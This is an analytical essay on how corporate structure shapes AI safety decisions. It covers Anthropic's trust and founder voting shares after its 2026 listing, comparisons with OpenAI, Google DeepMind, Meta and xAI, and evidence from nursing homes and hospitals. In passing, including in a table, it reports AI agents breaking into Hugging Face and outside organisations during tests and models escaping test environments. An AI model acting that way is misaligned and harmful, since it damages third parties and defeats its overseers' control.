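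Critics have long had a more basic worry, that shareholders could take away the trust's power. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post from before the listing, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and never showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If the required majority was low, or if a few friendly investors held enough shares to reach it, the trust might have had no real independence.

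*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter as it stood before the listing, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the approval of at least 75 percent of the board. With five directors, that meant four votes, so any two directors could block a change. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, its appointees could protect it. But a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't released, also governs the trust, and the charter's protection would do little if the agreement offered a way around it.

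The 2026 prospectus identifies a group that can do this when Anthropic is a listed company. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change, because changes need substantial agreement from several parties. Both may be right, because the votes for a change would be hard to assemble, but the people best placed to assemble them are the executives the trust is supposed to check and the staff who work for them.

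### The founders' 50.1 percent

Seven of Anthropic's founders belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. It keeps that percentage however many new shares Anthropic issues. The members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

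Anthropic's seven founders control far more of the company than they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists almost equal holdings for the founders, between 241 million and 245 million shares each, so the seven together own roughly 14 percent. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together carry only 49.9 percent of the general vote. Large partners such as Google and Amazon get Class N shares, which generally carry no vote.

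Employees have their own class, Class E, which votes on a few special matters. thezvi reports that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up some of their gains, though generous people may still want the company to move fast. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but they reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a legal way to help the founders defeat the trust.

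If Amodei wanted to release a model and the trust's four directors voted to stop him, he would lose the vote even if the other three directors supported him. He could then ask the trustees to reconsider, or try to overrule them. To overrule them he would need the employees' support and the founders' share, which he could use only if three of the other six founders agreed. Four founders could therefore block the attempt if they thought the model was too dangerous. So Amodei has less personal power than Zuckerberg or Musk, as long as his co-founders are willing to oppose him. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, which makes the leadership stable but doesn't suggest that they will often disagree.

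A good argument for the founders' control is that it protects the trust. Without it, pension funds, hedge funds or a hostile bidder could buy enough shares to elect the remaining directors and campaign against the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a warning in the prospectus that this control would make an unwanted merger or an attempt to vote out directors more difficult.

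In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the danger with Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A PBC's directors would be freer to refuse. Anthropic's founders could also vote down an offer that needed shareholders' approval.

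This defence works against outsiders who want more profit, but it doesn't help if the founders are wrong about a model. The trust most needs to be able to resist the founders' views, because although they believe in the mission, they also have to raise money, keep customers and stay ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed any case in which the trust removed a director or stopped something management wanted. That could mean the two have always agreed, or that they settle disagreements privately. Nobody outside knows what would happen in a serious dispute.

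The founders' share will eventually expire. Once most of the founders have left, board members will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but not until well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be strongest only after the decisions it was created for have already been made.

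### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that decisions it makes for its mission "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and could lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company says it may delay or abandon opportunities. Anthropic also warns in the filing that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that Class A investors can't decide a shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

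These warnings would make it hard for an investor who bought shares after reading them to claim later that nobody had said an expensive delay was possible. They make it less risky for the board to put safety first, but they don't require it to. thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would pay to reduce it, so that the company sounds as normal as possible.

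It is also hard to hold anyone to Anthropic's mission. The company's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and experts quoted by Boston 25 News say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that. Directors could argue that either a delay or an early release serves the mission, as they could at OpenAI.

Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, Amodei's 2 percent stake would be worth about $30 billion, of which he would keep about $6 billion. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $600 million and the causes he supports about $2.4 billion. The pledge makes him less likely to cut corners to get rich, but a founder who wants to do good with the money still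 has a reason to want a higher share price.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so it must now publish audited annual accounts and quarterly results, and report important events promptly. These disclosures can reveal facts about safety that a private company might not disclose. For example, the delay to its next model was in its stock market filing a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. But securities law only requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a failed test of a model's safeguards may never appear in a filing if Anthropic doesn't expect it to affect sales.

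Investors could also sue Anthropic for damages if it told them its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't, and the share price fell when the truth came out. That gives the company's lawyers a new reason to check what it says about safety. But damages go to people who lost money on the shares, so a suit over a false statement that endangered the public without moving the price would probably fail.

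At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the minimum stake needed to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit also fell from $30 billion to $2 million. As with OpenAI, though, a fund that sued might well complain that the directors were too cautious.

Share-price pressure is less visible in legal documents, but it may matter more. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the three months to September, to $16.8 billion, and thezvi described this as "not good growth". With expectations that high, a long delay could quickly disappoint the market. Employees whose pay depends on the shares would notice, as would customers considering a move to a rival.

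Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year on average, and can't easily cancel. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale brought in another $81 billion. Ignoring its other costs, it could pay for this computing for at least three years even if it earned nothing. It therefore wouldn't run out of money during a pause of a few months, but it could during a pause of several years, because it would still have to pay these bills while competitors took its customers.

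Public investors can sell their Anthropic shares, but the listing didn't give them the power to replace the board, remove a trustee or force a sale of the company. Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust chooses most of the directors. This exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and KSL reports that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's power is meant to provide independence from management, but in this case it legally allows a senior manager to help choose board candidates.

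There are few precedents for this. The listed PBCs that Boston 25 News mentions include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none makes a product that its own leaders say could be catastrophic.

### Google DeepMind

The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried for years to get something like Anthropic's independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had been negotiating for a separate legal structure, and had considered one used by nonprofits. They thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which made a separation even less likely.

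Google DeepMind instead has internal review councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that might approve the response when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. The senior staff who run these councils can bring expertise that an outside director would lack, but they work for the company whose models they review. If Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, disagreed with a council, the council would need support from someone above him.

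A company can easily dissolve an advisory body it created. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later after employees objected to some of the members. A trust with its own shares, like Anthropic's, would have been much harder to abolish.

Hassabis has superiors in a sense that Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk don't. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, could stop a release that Hassabis wanted, and Alphabet's board could stop one that Pichai wanted. Page and Brin, Google's founders, could then replace the directors, because their shares carry ten votes each and give them just over half of all votes. Pichai doesn't have enough votes to protect his own job. Alphabet also earns most of its money from other products, so it could afford to hold back a model for longer than a company that sells little else. But if Page and Brin wanted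 to catch up with OpenAI, they could use their voting power to speed up a release.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. He owns about 13 percent of the company, but his shares carry ten votes each, which gave him about 61 percent of the vote according to Meta's 2025 filings. The board could legally dismiss him or forbid a release, but he could then replace the directors at the next shareholder vote, and they know this when they decide whether to oppose him.

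Zuckerberg has more control than Anthropic's founders because he can elect Meta's whole board alone. The founders' 50.1 percent vote lets them elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and four people must act together to use it. Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns in 2026 showed that Zuckerberg was willing to accept a delay, but not that anyone else could have imposed one.

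Meta's record on children's safety suggests that outside shareholders in such a company can identify a serious problem early without being able to get it fixed. Activist investors raised the issue at annual meetings for years, but Meta resisted them, and their votes couldn't make Zuckerberg deal with it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

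### xAI

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. By May 2024, the company had given up that status and no longer had a legal duty to consider anyone beyond its shareholders. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI didn't announce the change, and the public learned of it when CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025.

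Losing public benefit corporation status probably made little practical difference to who could stop a release at xAI, because Musk controlled the company under both legal forms. But the case is evidence of how weak that status is on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have added other controls, such as a nonprofit or a trust that can appoint directors. xAI had no similar control that would remain after it lost the status.

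In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. Earlier filings with the US communications regulator showed that Musk held nearly four-fifths of the votes in SpaceX, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in 2026 also concentrated power with him. A SpaceX director who thought a new Grok model was dangerous could try to persuade the rest of the board. If Musk disagreed, the director would have no trust, nonprofit or independent safety committee to turn to, and Musk would have more power than any other shareholder to remove directors.

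## Does company structure change safety outcomes?

xAI's loss of its benefit-corporation status probably had little effect on the safety of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have given real powers to people other than the chief executive, so their structures could matter more. To show that they do, someone would have to establish that a company with the same leaders, staff, money and models would have fewer or milder failures under one structure than under another.

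For company structure to improve safety outcomes, it would have to change a decision, such as when to release a model, and that change would have to prevent harm. A delayed release is evidence only about whether the structure changed a decision.

### How structure could affect safety

Directors' legal duties have the most obvious connection to safety, but they do little by themselves. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some scholars consider the public benefit corporation (PBC) form nearly redundant because courts already give directors of ordinary corporations wide latitude. The PBC form allows directors to be cautious but doesn't require it. OpenAI has a stronger rule, under which its directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

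The power to dismiss an executive or block a release can work without anyone using it. An executive who expects a committee to reject a model may spend another month on its safeguards, so the committee no longer has a reason to reject it. Outsiders can't tell from a lack of vetoes alone whether this is happening or the committee approves everything.

A company that depends on investors has to keep them willing to fund it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a company filing that Lévesque cites. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026) argues that investors, who are usually assumed to push for speed, could come to push for safety because Anthropic's business relies on agents that it struggles to supervise. The article suggests rules like those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act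 of 2002, which requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and, at many public companies, requires an independent auditor to verify them.

However, the founders' control that protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders also leaves cautious investors with little influence. In Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, complains that this control "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism".

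Structure can also affect who works at a company. A credible mission may attract people who would object to cutting corners, but the company then pays them partly in shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. Ordinary corporations also employ people with strong principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), a researcher describes resigning after concluding that the restrictions in Google's contract with the Pentagon were even weaker than those in OpenAI's. Such a resignation may embarrass a company, but it also removes someone who would have argued for caution.

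Finally, structure affects who can sue to enforce a company's mission. People harmed by a model can sue a company of any legal form, but very few people can sue over its mission. Anthropic's trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. The company and some long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees, as Anthropic's legal advisers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but presumably wouldn't sue trustees who let it make money unsafely. By contrast, two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's agreements.

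### What happened under each structure in 2026

| Developer | Legal form | Who can halt a release | 2026 incident | 2026 delay or restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | The chief executive, or the nonprofit's SSC | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Training pauses; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that chooses most directors | The chief executive or the board | Models broke into outside organisations during tests | Mythos held back for four months; next model's pretraining put off |
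| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | Its own head, or Alphabet's chief executive or board | Test incidents disclosed | Gemini 4 Argon first offered with restricted access |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg; the board on paper | Test incidents disclosed | A Muse model delayed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk; SpaceX's board on paper | No agent break-in publicly known | None publicly known |

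Some companies with a mission in their charter had serious incidents, and some without one held models back. A mission-led structure therefore doesn't always prevent incidents, and companies without one can also delay models. Structure may still affect safety, because OpenAI might have had more incidents as an ordinary corporation and Meta might have had fewer as a public benefit corporation.

### Why these companies can't settle the question

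Even a perfect safety ranking of the five companies could not provide strong statistical evidence that the PBC form improves safety. The most favorable result would put the two PBCs first and second. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so if structure made no difference, the PBCs would still take the top two places one time in ten.

A larger group gives a more striking result. When SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety policies in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second. The chance of two particular companies taking the top two places at random is

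$$\frac{1}{\binom{12}{2}} = \frac{1}{66},$$

or about 1.5 percent. This probably isn't luck, though it's easier to find a pattern after seeing the scores than to predict it. But the grades were for written policies, and the founders' beliefs could explain them just as well. People who fear advanced AI are more likely to set up a trust and also more likely to write a detailed safety policy. The policy might have been just as good without the trust. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, so the two companies share some of their habits and aren't really independent cases.

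Comparing one company before and after it changes legal form would remove some of the differences between founders. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, and its agents broke into Hugging Face nine months later. But its models had become far more capable by then, and its earlier ones probably couldn't have carried out the attack under any structure.

Companies also disclose different amounts, which makes their safety records harder to compare. By November Anthropic had reported four break-ins, according to The Korea Times, partly because it had searched its past test records. xAI's lack of known incidents could mean that it had fewer, monitored less or disclosed less. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to make much public.

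Individual decisions can be more informative than company totals. The SSC's two formal requests to delay OpenAI models are the best evidence that a company's structure changed what it did. OpenAI has not published what it fixed during the delays or whether management would have waited anyway, so outsiders can't know whether the requests made anyone safer.

### The AI Now Institute's comparison

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined whether company structure held Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to their stated missions. Her November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a public-interest AI research organisation, describes how each company is set up and then examines its practices. Because OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation, she can also compare structures over time.

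Lévesque concludes that all three companies respond to the market in the end, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI models, which forces every developer to keep raising money. In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary from two weeks before the study, she also argues that corporate structure alone doesn't make companies deliver on their missions.

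The delays of 2026 count against the word "any". Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had already paid to build. These decisions may have served the companies' long-term financial interest by protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits, but almost every delay could be explained this way, and then no evidence could prove the conclusion wrong. A fair test needs a delay that the company's leaders expected to leave it permanently poorer, and none of the 2026 delays clearly meets that condition.

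Lévesque's claim about structure alone is better supported. Google and Meta restricted or delayed models even though neither had a trust or a controlling nonprofit, so something other than legal structure must be able to lead companies to show restraint. Fear of a public disaster, pressure from governments and the views of individual leaders are all plausible causes.

She expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentives to put the mission first and to give activist shareholders new opportunities. It is too early to judge this prediction, because Anthropic listed its shares only in November and had probably decided on its training delay before then. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. She wonders, for example, whether American companies will make their models refuse fewer requests if they lose customers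 to Chinese models that answer almost anything.

### Who causes a mission to drift?

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Suppose a small shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting the offer and would pay $5,000 to keep the company clean. If there is a one in a million chance that this shareholder's choice decides the outcome, the shareholder values the expected harm from accepting at only half a cent. Each shareholder therefore accepts, even if all of them would prefer a clean company. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to keep the share price high and the bidder away.

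Founders can defend against this by taking power from shareholders, for example with special voting shares or a board that resembles a charity's. Weiss (2026) calls OpenAI's capped-profit structure and Anthropic's trust "aligned structuring", because they are meant to align a startup's incentives with humanity's.

*Amoral Drift* argues that these defences are aimed at the wrong people. Private AI companies have few dispersed shareholders, and the danger comes instead from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which made its employees' shares far more valuable. Altman said in 2023 that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The nonprofit's board did not answer to shareholders, so it may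 also have been slow to see how employees and Microsoft would react when it dismissed Altman.

The chapter describes this account of the dismissal as speculative, but it fits what happened better than a theory about shareholders does. A similar alliance of founders and employees could overrule the trust at Anthropic. Dissolving the trust would be harder. NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders, so any one co-founder could block it.

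But employees don't always favor growth. Some of OpenAI's staff warned about unsafe cybersecurity tests before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for speed. Employees with valuable shares may want their company to be careful, especially if they think an accident could make those shares worthless.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, two other Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), describe nearly the opposite danger. They object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of it to give up for humanity. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board to protect its social mission, and that board fought the company's owner, Unilever, over sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Fried and Reiter think the tension between profit and mission may be unmanageable.

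*Amoral Drift* warns that the guardians of a mission will be too weak, while Fried and Reiter worry that strong guardians will harm investors. Investors who fear that a trust will waste their money may demand weaker protections of the mission before they invest, as some did when they made their funding conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. Fried and Reiter's objection also matters for safety, because unaccountable guardians can sacrifice profit without making a model any safer.

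Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law so that AI startups must have a safety committee on their boards. The requirement wouldn't guarantee a good committee, but it would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. A rule that applied to every company would also make it harder for investors to reward the one with the weakest protections.

Research on other industries gives some support to mission-led ownership. *Amoral Drift* cites studies of businesses owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States. These businesses tend to be reasonably profitable, and keeping the foundation's directors separate from the business's managers seems to help protect the mission. OpenAI has little of this separation, since most of its directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the business.

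### Nursing homes and hospitals

Nursing homes provide a much larger comparison, because thousands of nonprofit and for-profit homes offer the same service. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in the medical journal BMJ, reviewed 82 studies of quality of care, covering 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, every statistically significant comparison favoured nonprofit homes. Three studies consistently favoured for-profit homes, and the rest had mixed results.

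In the pooled results, nonprofit nursing homes had about 11 percent more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes, and their residents had 9 percent lower odds of pressure sores. If 10 percent of residents in for-profit homes had sores, for example, about 9.2 percent would in nonprofit homes. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer violations in government inspections, but these differences could have been due to chance.

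These studies didn't assign residents to homes at random. For-profit homes may have sicker or poorer residents, and families who choose a nonprofit home may visit more and complain sooner. Grabowski and colleagues (2013) tried to correct for this by using how much closer people lived to one type of home than to the other. That distance affects which type they go to but should have little to do with how ill they are. They still found fewer hospital stays within 30 days and better recovery in nonprofit homes, so ownership probably has a modest effect on care.

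Hospitals that change from nonprofit to for-profit status are a closer parallel to OpenAI. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. The converted hospitals' profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points at the others. But the researchers found no significant difference in how patients' death rates changed, or in how often patients received recommended treatments.

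An earlier, less reassuring study (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that death rates rose in the first year or two after hospitals became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits increased. The harm was much smaller after that. The two studies looked at different periods and patients, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

Hospitals often convert because they need money, which makes both results harder to interpret. New owners may cut staff, but they may also buy equipment the hospital couldn't afford. A finding of no change could mean that the profit motive does no harm, or that new money made up for the harm. OpenAI's defenders similarly argue that the restructuring paid for better research.

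### What carries over to AI

The most useful parallel among these industries is that customers can't easily judge quality. A family choosing a nursing home can't see whether staff will turn a patient at night, and the public can't see whether an AI developer is monitoring its agents. A company that wants more profit can save money on work that outsiders can't see. This is a good reason to expect ownership to affect safety in AI too, but we can't infer from it how large the effect is.

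The measurements used for nursing homes are harder to apply to AI developers. Nurses can count pressure sores, and inspectors can visit thousands of homes with the same checklist, but AI developers have no common way to count even the times a model escapes its test environment.

Nursing homes and hospitals need licences whoever owns them, so the studies mostly compare organisations that meet some minimum standard. Frontier AI developers face few such requirements. Ownership could matter more for AI because the law leaves so many decisions to the company, or less because competition pushes all the companies towards the same choices.

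Most importantly, the studies compare nonprofits with for-profit companies, and a PBC is a for-profit company. They are therefore more relevant to the nonprofit OpenAI of 2015 than to today's OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers can't easily repeat the comparison with listed PBCs because, according to Head Topics, there are fewer than two dozen.
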